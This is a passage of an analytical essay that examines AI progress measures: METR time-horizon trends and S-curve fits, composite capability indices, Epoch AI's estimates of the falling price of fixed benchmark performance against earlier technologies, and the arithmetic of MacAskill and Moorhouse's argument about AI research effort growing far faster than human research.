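The fitted S-curve also implies a maximum time horizon, which can be checked against later models. An S-curve of this kind rises most steeply at half its final height. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to it must level off at no more than about four and a half hours. The last model in the paper's data was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, although METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the curve's maximum.

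Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which an AI system's horizon depends on its basic abilities multiplied by its skill at step-by-step reasoning. Both factors follow their own S-curves. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential until the last one flattens, after which only a new breakthrough would restore growth. The model stays close to METR's old trend until early July 2026 and then levels off. By November, the horizon had not visibly levelled off and had run ahead of the old trend. Cotra calculated that the old trend would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, her median forecast was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was 40 hours, a standard working week.

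A separate forecast, for tasks that a model must solve without writing out its reasoning, also proved too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon on such tasks at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had earlier predicted that horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The specific slowdowns that Ge and colleagues fitted have therefore proved wrong, but they presented their curves as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and their more general point still holds, because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. METR also makes this point in its own defence, noting that tiny changes in the early data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect slower growth that doesn't depend on curve fitting. It attributes the recent speed to the rapid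 expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly.

### From longer tasks to "more capable"

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) start from the seven-month doubling time and conclude that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year" and will be over 1,000 times as capable as today within six years. Their arithmetic is right, since doubling every seven months for six years gives a factor of about 1,250. They add that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

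These factors measure growth in the length of the tasks, but they are commonly treated as growth in capability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reports that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months. Understanding AI is more careful and puts "harder" in quotation marks when it calculates that GPT-5 could complete tasks 5,400 times as long as GPT-2's.

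In METR's formula with β at 1, a model's odds of success on any given task rise in proportion to its horizon. After a year of the old trend, a success rate of 10% rises to 27%, 50% rises to 77%, and 95% rises to 98%. After six years, a success rate of 1% rises to 93%. These are large improvements, and the last could turn a useless system into a valuable one. The odds grow about threefold in one year and about a thousandfold in six, but it isn't obvious that anything else grows by those multiples.

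Some doublings are also easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the earlier growth took less improvement in AI than it appeared to. It cannot explain the fast pace since GPT-5, because all the models in the table above are well past that range.

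Task length may not be a very meaningful measure for extremely long tasks. A thousandfold increase from 12 hours is 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration, so different reasonable ways of extending the task set could give quite different trends.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the problem affects every measure of AI capability. Measuring how much better one model is than another requires a scale on which each step represents the same improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. No such scale exists for capability. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but a small gain in score may reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. If Lewis is right, lowering the thousandfold figure would not correct it, because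 no number would be right.

### Joining many tests into one index

Composite indices try to solve the problem of tests that wear out. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Indices of this kind use a method from exam design called item response theory, which gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D. In a simple form:

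expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once.

Models that have taken more than one test make it possible to place those tests on a single scale. Suppose an old model scores 50% on a test and a new one scores 88%. The new model's odds of a correct answer are about seven times as high. If the new model then scores 50% on a harder test that separates models equally sharply, the old model should score about 12% on that test, so its score can be estimated without running it. The index can therefore continue after the first test saturates, provided that enough models have taken both.

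One unit of the ECI is a step in capability that multiplies a model's odds on a typical test by a fixed amount. The zero point is arbitrary, as with Elo ratings, but rates of change can be compared, at least if steps at different points on the scale count as equal. METR used the ECI to compare rates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result compares AI progress only with earlier AI progress, so it includes no human rate.

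An index and a time horizon can agree closely. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared a composite score with METR's horizons for 14 reasoning models and found that a fitted line explained about 98% of the variation. He used the line to predict a horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos before METR had measured it. The agreement makes it less likely that either trend is an accident of one set of tasks, but it doesn't show how much useful work an index point represents. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

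## The falling price of AI performance against earlier technologies

Money has a scale with equal steps, which capability may lack, as Lewis argues. Researchers can therefore fix a test score, find the cheapest model that reaches it, and track how the cost changes from year to year. The score then only has to separate models that are good enough from models that are not. This price of fixed performance can be compared with the price of a battery or a kilowatt-hour. The ratios to DNA sequencing, computing, batteries and electricity come from Epoch AI's September 2026 study, which uses this measure.

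### How Epoch AI measured the price

Developers usually charge for AI by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Token prices can mislead because the number of tokens used per answer can also change. 虎嗅's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the study, gives an example in which the price per token falls tenfold but a model uses thirty times as many tokens on a hard problem, so the answer costs three times as much. Epoch AI therefore priced answers instead of tokens.

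The study covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Most recent models can use more or less computation on a question, so each has a curve on which higher scores cost more. Epoch AI compared the curves of many models to find the lowest cost of each score at each date, then fitted a trend to those costs. The study's main benchmark is GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA questions. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI tracked the cost of scoring at least 81.25% on it.

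In the fitted trend, the price of AI performance falls 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, but the rate varies by subject. Roodman and Bye give 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The published comparison has AI's price falling four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing. Using games alone would lower that figure to between 3 and 3.6, and using mathematics alone would raise it to between 4.3 and 4.6.

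A steady trend also hides some abrupt changes. TechSpot reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A measurement that spring would have shown a much slower fall.

### The 725-fold example

The price fell faster in the study's best-known example than it did on average. OpenAI's o3, which Roodman and Bye date to January 2025, could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. Roodman and Bye illustrate both rates with a $50,000 car, which would cost $296 after two years at the average rate and $69 after a year and a half at the example's rate.

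A 725-fold fall over 18 months is about 81-fold a year. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen 47-fold in that time.

Much of the difference comes from how recently models first reached the score. A score of 75% was still close to the best available at the start of 2025, and the price of a newly reached score falls about 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for something only its model can do, until competitors catch up. There are also more savings to find early on, because the first model to reach a score is often a large one built to be capable rather than cheap, and engineers can then train a smaller model on its answers.

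Age does not explain everything, however. If the log rate of decline slowed steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years, the price would drop about 140-fold in the first 18 months. Even a constant 75-fold a year would give only a 650-fold drop over those 18 months. The example is therefore unusually fast even among new performance levels, and a poor guide to what a buyer should expect.

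On the same assumption, the price of a performance level is falling at the 13-fold average when the level is about 15 months old. The average would have been higher if the sample had contained a larger share of recently reached scores, and lower with a larger share of old ones.

### Decades of data against three years

Roodman and Bye's ratios compare log rates, so each ratio is also the number of years an older technology took to become 13 times cheaper. The yearly percentages below, except AI's, are calculated from those ratios.

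| Technology | Period of the data | Average yearly fall in price | Years to become 13 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 92% | 1 |
| DNA sequencing | over two decades | 47% | 4 |
| Computing | 1940 to 2001 | 35% | 6 |
| Lithium batteries | 1991 to 2024 | 13% | 18 |
| Electricity | the century to 1973 | 4.6% | 54 |

Roodman and Bye say coarser evidence suggests that AI's price decline has kept this pace since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. That is still at most five years, compared with six decades for computing and ten decades for electricity.

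Averages over long periods hide shorter periods of faster progress. Kurzweil estimated that computing speed per dollar was doubling every year by 2001. AI's price is falling 3.7 times as fast as that rate implies, compared with six times as fast as the long-run average.

The difference is larger for DNA sequencing. *Economic AI*, an article from the asset manager Robeco, notes that the cost of sequencing fell by more than 99% between 2003 and 2013, but much of that fall came within a few years. Sequencing a human genome cost about $7 million in October 2007, $340,000 a year later and $29,000 in October 2010, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Laboratories were switching to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once.

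The price therefore fell about 21-fold in the first of the three years, faster than AI's average annual fall. Over all three it fell about 250-fold, or 6.3-fold a year. AI's price has fallen only 1.4 times as fast as that, rather than four times as fast. The averages in Roodman's full report don't support the claim in its description that AI's price has fallen faster than the prices of these technologies "ever" did.

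Choosing the best three years for sequencing is unfair in the other direction, because the AI data cover nearly the whole commercial life of language models. A comparison matched by stage of development would need a common starting event, yearly prices from that event onwards, and periods of equal length. One possible starting event is the first commercial sale, which for lithium-ion batteries was in 1991. The fall in AI prices would then be compared with the fall in battery prices from 1991 to about 1996.

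The comparison could also start when a much better method arrives. That would mean comparing DNA sequencing prices after 2007 with AI prices since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The two starting points would give different results for sequencing, because it was already about thirty years old when its price collapsed.

A 2025 chart by the investment firm BOND compares the price of AI with the prices of electricity and computer memory by lining them up at "year 0". Year 0 is the first year of available data, not the year the technology appeared. For an old technology, that may be long after its price began to fall, so lining up the charts does not ensure that technologies are compared at the same stage.

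The comparison also involves different kinds of goods. A kilowatt-hour was the same product in 1973 as in 1900, so the electricity series tracks the price of one good over decades. The AI average keeps adding newly reached scores, each at the stage when its price falls fastest. The closest equivalent for batteries would be to track the price of matching each new record in energy density from the day it was set.

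### Earlier estimates and the causes of the fall

Claims of a tenfold yearly fall in price predate Epoch AI's study. The investor Guido Appenzeller published one in November 2024, and Sam Altman repeated the figure in *Three Observations* in February 2025. Altman's example was a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which is well over tenfold a year. The price in the o3 example likewise fell faster than Epoch AI's average. An earlier Epoch AI study of token prices found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

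In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used the cost of running whole benchmarks to estimate that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, then estimated how cost changed over time at a constant score. Their data run from April 2024 to late 2025, so they miss the first years of commercial language models. Like Epoch AI, they found that the rate depended on the performance level. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

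Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the price decline. Any company can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of the hardware. The price trend for these models should therefore mostly reflect technical progress. Dividing that trend by the fall in hardware prices, which they estimate at 30% a year, leaves the contribution of better algorithms. Any difference between the overall price trend and the open-weight trend can be attributed to competition and other causes.

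| Yearly reduction factor | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition and other causes | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All causes, multiplied together | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The algorithmic figure, about threefold a year, is similar on both tests. The competition figure is much less certain because it comes from dividing one noisy estimate by another. The 90% interval for the overall fall in price runs from 2.4 to 11.5 on GPQA Diamond and from 5.3 to 26 on mathematics. On a third benchmark, which tests software repairs, the interval is so wide that the price may not have fallen at all.

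If the mathematics result is right, closed models are getting cheaper faster than open ones. That would fit Tabarrok's (2026) inference in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because the companies' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance.

Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. In log terms, that accounts for about a sixth of AI's 13-fold fall in price. The price of AI therefore depends partly on the price of computing, since any saving on chips also makes AI cheaper, and savings in software lower its price further.

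### The cheapest model and the rest of the market

Few people choose a model by looking for the cheapest one that passes a test. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, the yearly fall in price shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and from 11.7-fold to 7-fold on mathematics.

Economists who build price indices find even slower declines. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combines about 21,000 posted token prices with a capability scale fitted to 64 benchmarks. It estimates that the price of a constant level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an interval from 10% to 59%. The prices of existing models hardly changed. Most of the fall came in three months of 2025, when better models were released at similar prices, and there was no fall in the first seven months of 2026.

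*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of AI performance falls by about 70% a year. Its index gives more weight to heavily used models and holds features such as output speed constant.

The choice among these estimates changes the comparison with earlier technologies considerably:

| Estimate | What it prices | Yearly reduction factor | Speed relative to DNA sequencing | Speed relative to computing |
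|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | cheapest answer at a fixed score | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | benchmark runs on the most cost-efficient models | 5 to 10 | 2.5 to 3.6 | 3.8 to 5.4 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | tokens, weighted by use | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Zhu | tokens, all models equally | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Zhu estimates that AI has been getting cheaper more slowly than DNA sequencing did. This estimate is based on token prices, so it does not refute Epoch AI. Answers can get cheaper even at the same token price if newer models need fewer tokens for the same question. Zhu also tried to price completed tasks and could not establish any fall. Those data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, and the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, so Zhu says the data cannot be used to test the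 13-fold figure.

Epoch AI's number is probably the better guide for a buyer with one well-defined task who is willing to switch models every few months. The indices better reflect what the market as a whole charges for a given capability.

### Subsidies and tuning to the tests

In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies have lost a great deal of investors' money, and that when customers pay less than an answer costs to produce, the low price reflects a subsidy rather than better technology. Lehr expected the curve to be much flatter if these losses were included.

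Subsidies distort the price trend only if they grow as a share of the true cost. If customers had always paid half the true cost, the price would be too low at every date but would fall at the correct rate. If the true cost instead fell 10-fold a year while prices fell 13-fold, customers who paid the full cost at the start would be paying about 46% of it after three years. Losses on that scale are imaginable, so subsidies could explain the gap between 10-fold and 13-fold. They could not explain most of the roughly 2,200-fold fall in prices over three years, because if costs had not fallen at all, investors would now be paying more than 99.9% of the bill.

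The open-weight results support the same conclusion. A company that hosts someone else's model has less reason to sell at a loss for years, yet prices for open-weight models still fell more than fourfold a year on both tests. However, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, launched at promotional prices that their developers later raised. A study that records the lowest price at each date will include these temporary prices.

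Training for the test is harder to rule out. Epoch AI acknowledges that some models may have been trained this way, according to 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. A small, cheap model trained on GPQA-style questions can match a large one on GPQA while being much worse at everything else. Epoch AI's method would count the two as equal and record a large fall in price.

Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's capability scale behaved differently for newer models, which suggests that test questions had leaked into training data. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the estimated annual fall in price from 53% to 30% under one way of handling measurement error, and from 59% to 32% under another. Under Zhu's main method, the change was smaller and could have been chance. A price index depends on how far apart models are in capability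 as well as on their ranking, and inflated scores distort those gaps before they change the ranking.

This problem affects Epoch AI's result somewhat differently, because the result doesn't rely on a combined scale and all five of its benchmarks show steep price falls. A developer would have had to tune cheap models to all five to produce the whole pattern. Tuning could still have exaggerated the fall on any one of them, including GPQA Diamond.

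### Higher spending at the frontier

Although the price of a fixed score is falling, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the top-scoring model on their three benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. They explain that if computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

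Some of AI's progress on tests has come from spending more per question. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the best scores improved 48% faster than scores adjusted for this higher spending. The difference was only 12% on the software benchmark and 14% on the mathematics benchmark.

Development costs are also rising. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

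People spent more on electricity as it became cheaper and they found more uses for it, so rising total spending on AI is not by itself an objection to the comparison. The rising cost of the best answer is a stronger objection, because it means that different users face opposite trends. Work that a 2025 model already did well now costs a small fraction of its earlier price, but a company whose task only the newest model can do pays more per task than last year's leading users did.

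Epoch AI similarly concedes, in a discussion of what newer training methods have achieved, that models can now complete harder tasks partly because they take more steps, which users pay for every time. This expense may not last, because prices fall fastest for newly reached levels of performance.

Even a correct price for an answer covers only part of the cost of finished work. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, who goes by Mira, says the full cost also includes retries, automated checks and the person who signs off the result, and expects this total to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

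The arithmetic supports her when people check the answers. Suppose a laboratory pays 30 cents for an AI answer and $5 for the few minutes a specialist needs to check it. A 725-fold fall in the price of the answer lowers the total by only about 6%, from $5.30 to about $5.00. If a program can check the answer for a hundredth of a cent, the same price fall lowers the total about 600-fold.

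## Growth of AI research effort against growth in human researchers

When an AI answer gets cheaper because it takes less computation, the same computers can also produce more answers. MacAskill and Moorhouse build their claim that AI research effort grows more than 500 times faster than human research effort on this fact. Their argument of March 2025 has six steps:

1. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year, so the same hardware can run ten times as many copies.
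2. The hardware available for running models grows 2.5-fold a year.
3. The number of copies, which they call the "AI population", can therefore grow 25-fold a year.
4. AI research effort grows at least as fast as the AI population.
5. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so AI research effort grows 600 times faster, or 82 times in log rates.
6. AI research effort keeps growing quickly after it has caught up with human research effort. Total research effort then rises so steeply that a century of technological progress takes less than a decade.

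### The tenfold gain in efficiency

The tenfold figure comes from the prices of two models. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a version of GPT-3.5 that scored 64.8% on MMLU. By early 2025, a cloud company charged about $0.04 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta that scored 73%. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this 500-fold fall in less than three years as around tenfold a year. The two prices are about 28 months apart, so the fall is closer to 15-fold a year.

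A different test could have given a very different figure. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, and 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam. Replacing the tenfold figure with these would put the AI population's growth at 61-fold or 8-fold a year, respectively.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a theoretical reason for the tenfold figure, based on effective compute. This is the computation used to train a model, adjusted upward for more efficient algorithms. Training computation grows about 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become about three times as efficient, so effective compute grows more than tenfold. They say that doubling effective compute very roughly halves the cost of running a model of the same ability, which would match the fall in price.

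One of their footnotes weakens the case for this match. Halving a model's number of parameters halves the cost of running it. The best amount of training data also halves, and because training computation depends on parameters multiplied by data, it falls to a quarter. A fourfold gain in effective compute therefore halves the running cost, and a tenfold gain cuts it only by a factor of about 3.2. On that basis, the AI population would grow 8-fold a year.

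Falling prices also overstate the growth in copies, whichever test is used. Part of any fall in price comes from cheaper hardware, which the 2.5-fold growth in hardware already includes, so multiplying the two figures counts it twice. Another part comes from companies accepting lower profits, which doesn't produce extra copies. Only better algorithms let a given chip run more copies. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms contribute about a threefold gain a year, close to the 3.2-fold implied by the footnote.

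### The inputs in late 2026

Newer data raise the estimate for hardware. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes a surge in 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow about 2.5-fold a year too.

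Raw computing capacity is an incomplete guide to how many agents the hardware can run, because agents also need memory and fast connections between chips. Li takes these into account in the estimate that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. The choice of inputs changes the result considerably:

| Inputs | Efficiency gain a year | Hardware growth a year | Growth in AI population a year |
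|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Price fall estimated by Epoch AI, agent capacity | 13 | 4.6 | 60 |
| Better algorithms only, agent capacity | 3.2 | 4.6 | 15 |
| Better algorithms only, raw computing capacity | 3.2 | 2.6 | 8 |

The 60-fold figure counts cheaper hardware twice, so the last two rows are more defensible. Measured by log growth rates, even 8-fold growth is 54 times as fast as growth in human researchers. It is also faster than the fivefold growth in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, so their argument doesn't depend on the 25-fold figure.

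The calculation also assumes that research keeps a constant share of the computing power used to run models. Research competes with paying customers for this computing power, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. At OpenAI, however, research's share seems to be growing. The company reported in September that its researchers' use of coding agents was growing faster than use by its other teams.

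### Copies and researchers

More copies mean more research only if each copy can do research. Llama 3.1 8B can't do much research, so running 25 times as many copies would add very little. The argument depends on the price trend for a model as good as a human researcher, which nobody can measure before such a model exists.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that equating AI research effort with the number of copies is open to dispute, but they think the assumption is probably too cautious. Developers can use extra computing power to run smarter models as well as more copies, and a few brilliant researchers may achieve more than a crowd of average ones. Their example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. But the game is also a reason not to measure research effort by counting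 copies, since the weaker players' numbers did not make up for Kasparov's greater skill.

AI agents could soon outnumber human researchers. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. The world has roughly ten million human researchers. If each agent counted as one researcher, and companies used them all for research, AI researchers would outnumber human ones even if the models did not improve.

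Measuring AI by the human work it replaces can be just as misleading. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. At 2,000 hours a year each, that is 15 years of work for all ten million researchers. This measure wrongly implies that AI research effort overtook human research effort years ago. It plainly overstates AlphaFold's contribution, because nobody would have spent 15 years of the world's research on protein structures. The value of AlphaFold's output depends on what it adds to research as a whole, which is much harder to measure.

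### The parity condition

The ratio of growth rates has little effect on total research until AI's contribution is comparable to that of people. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this point parity. They describe it in a footnote as the point when AI adds as much to research output as doubling the number of human researchers would, and in the main text as the point when AI systems can collectively do almost all the cognitive work of research.

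These two conditions can be far apart. Suppose that AI does a share s of all research tasks almost instantly, that people do the rest, and that no task can replace another. If all human researchers move to the remaining tasks, research speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s)

When AI can do half the tasks, research output doubles, which meets the footnote's condition. But adding more copies of the AI then doesn't raise output further, because people are already working as fast as they can on the other half. To make research ten times faster, AI would have to do 90% of the tasks. The argument therefore depends on the stronger condition, unless extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others.

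In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity was likely within two decades and fairly likely within years. They extrapolated METR's time-horizon trend to predict that within three to six years AI would automate many tasks that take experts up to a month. Progress has been faster than they predicted. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks about a working week long. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month in mid-2027, a little over two years after their forecast.

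OpenAI's records of its own research are more direct evidence, because they cover work that researchers actually wanted done. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimates how often agents complete a task without human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

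In seven months, the odds of success rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. If the odds rise in proportion to the time horizon, as in the simple version of METR's formula, the horizon doubled every 4.6 months based on the shorter tasks and every 3.8 months based on the longer ones. These figures are close to METR's estimate, although OpenAI used different tasks and a different method.

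Success rates also differ greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. The 46% average therefore doesn't apply to every part of a researcher's job.

The 46% figure is also not a share of all research, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Use of agents grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

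Running time is a poor substitute for these success rates. Jungco (2026) remarks in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday may sound like additional researchers. If an agent's hour were worth a human's, OpenAI would get about four times as much research done as its staff could alone. The company says only that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research and that overall progress will probably grow more slowly than its activity figures.

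All this evidence comes from AI development, which suits AI unusually well because most of the work takes place on computers and many results are easy to check. OpenAI's figures show rapid progress towards parity in that field, but parity across all research would also have to include fields such as chemistry and medicine.

### From research effort to a century of progress

Even after parity, 25-fold growth in research effort would not mean 25-fold growth in technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse connect the two with an idea production function, an equation that economists use to relate research to technological progress:

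g = α × S^λ / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. In practice, A is total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. The constant α converts the units. The two exponents represent different reasons why extra research brings diminishing returns:

- λ represents "stepping on toes". When more people work at once, they are more likely to duplicate one another's work. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast.
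- β represents "fishing out". Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. With β at 2.4, doubling the level of technology makes the next 1% gain about five times as hard.

If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse define a century of progress as a hundred years of growth at that rate, which raises A about 3.4-fold.

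#### How much more research a decade would need

One can find the required research effort without knowing β. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A^β shows that the total rise in A^β over any period is proportional to the sum of S^λ over that period. The ordinary century and the accelerated decade start with the same technology and must end with the same technology, so they need the same sum. If R is research effort relative to its starting level, the condition is:

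∫₀¹⁰ R(t)^λ dt = ∫₀¹⁰⁰ (1.04^t)^λ dt

With λ at 1, the right-hand side is 1,262. This means that a century of 4% growth contains as much research as today's workforce would do in 1,262 years, and the accelerated decade has to contain the same amount. If effort grows at a steady rate from its present level, it must rise about 850-fold by the end of the decade. Lower values of λ require much more:

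| λ | Speed-up from 100 times as many researchers | Required rise over the decade | Growth factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 850 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 2,560 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 25,000 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 145,000 | 3.3 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75 but arrive at a rise of "600 or more". In their calculation, research effort jumps 21.5-fold at the start, which makes progress ten times as fast, and then grows by 40% a year to offset fishing out. Over ten years this gives a rise of about 620-fold. The 40% is ten times 4%, but research effort must now grow as much in one year as it used to in ten, and 4% a year compounds to 48% over ten years. With growth of 48% a year, the rise is about 1,090-fold.

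They also say that growth of about 100% a year would be enough without the initial jump. At that rate, the equation above gives only about 82 years of progress in a decade. A full century needs growth of about 119% a year, which produces the 2,560-fold rise in the table.

These corrections hardly affect the conclusion because the projected growth is so large. In the conservative scenario, training runs stop growing at parity and no feedback loop speeds up AI software. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year and hardware doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. With the paper's values of λ and β, the equation gives about 285 years of progress and a 33-fold rise in technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse give slightly more, at over 300 years and about 50-fold. The same growth in research effort would bring a century of progress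 as long as λ was above about 0.27.

They cite evidence that λ is above 0.5, and a study suggesting that it could be close to 1 for AI. There, about half of the apparent "stepping on toes" effect came from a decline in researchers' average ability as the profession grew. Copies of a model would avoid that decline, but they might duplicate one another's work more than people do, because they share the same training and may tend to have the same ideas. Existing estimates of λ can't settle this, because they come from a human workforce that grew slowly over many decades.

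#### Whether harder ideas undermine the argument

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) provides the usual evidence for fishing out. MacAskill and Moorhouse report from it that the effective number of researchers grew roughly 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed about the same. By 2020, each unit of research effort therefore contributed about a twentieth as much to growth as it had in 1930.

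The argument already accounts for this finding, though it may look like an objection. New ideas would also get harder for human researchers to find over the next hundred years, so β drops out when one compares their century with AI's decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse take their human growth rate from the same study, which estimated that research effort grew by 4.3% a year.

Ideas become harder to find, which limits how much faster technology improves. If research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade, its log growth rate is 41 times that of human research effort, but it produces 285 years of progress in those ten years, or 28 times the usual pace. Growth in research effort is therefore a poor measure of growth in technology, even before considering delays outside research.

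### Experiments and laboratories

Research takes more than thinking. A chemist also needs reagents, instruments and time for reactions to finish. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this in a footnote by splitting research effort into cognitive labour, C, and physical labour and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 comes from US data on labour's share of research spending. If laboratories don't grow during the decade, AI cognitive effort has to grow more to compensate. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold to be cautious. For steady growth over the decade, the integral gives 74,000-fold, which requires cognitive effort to a little more than triple each year, so fivefold annual growth would still be enough.

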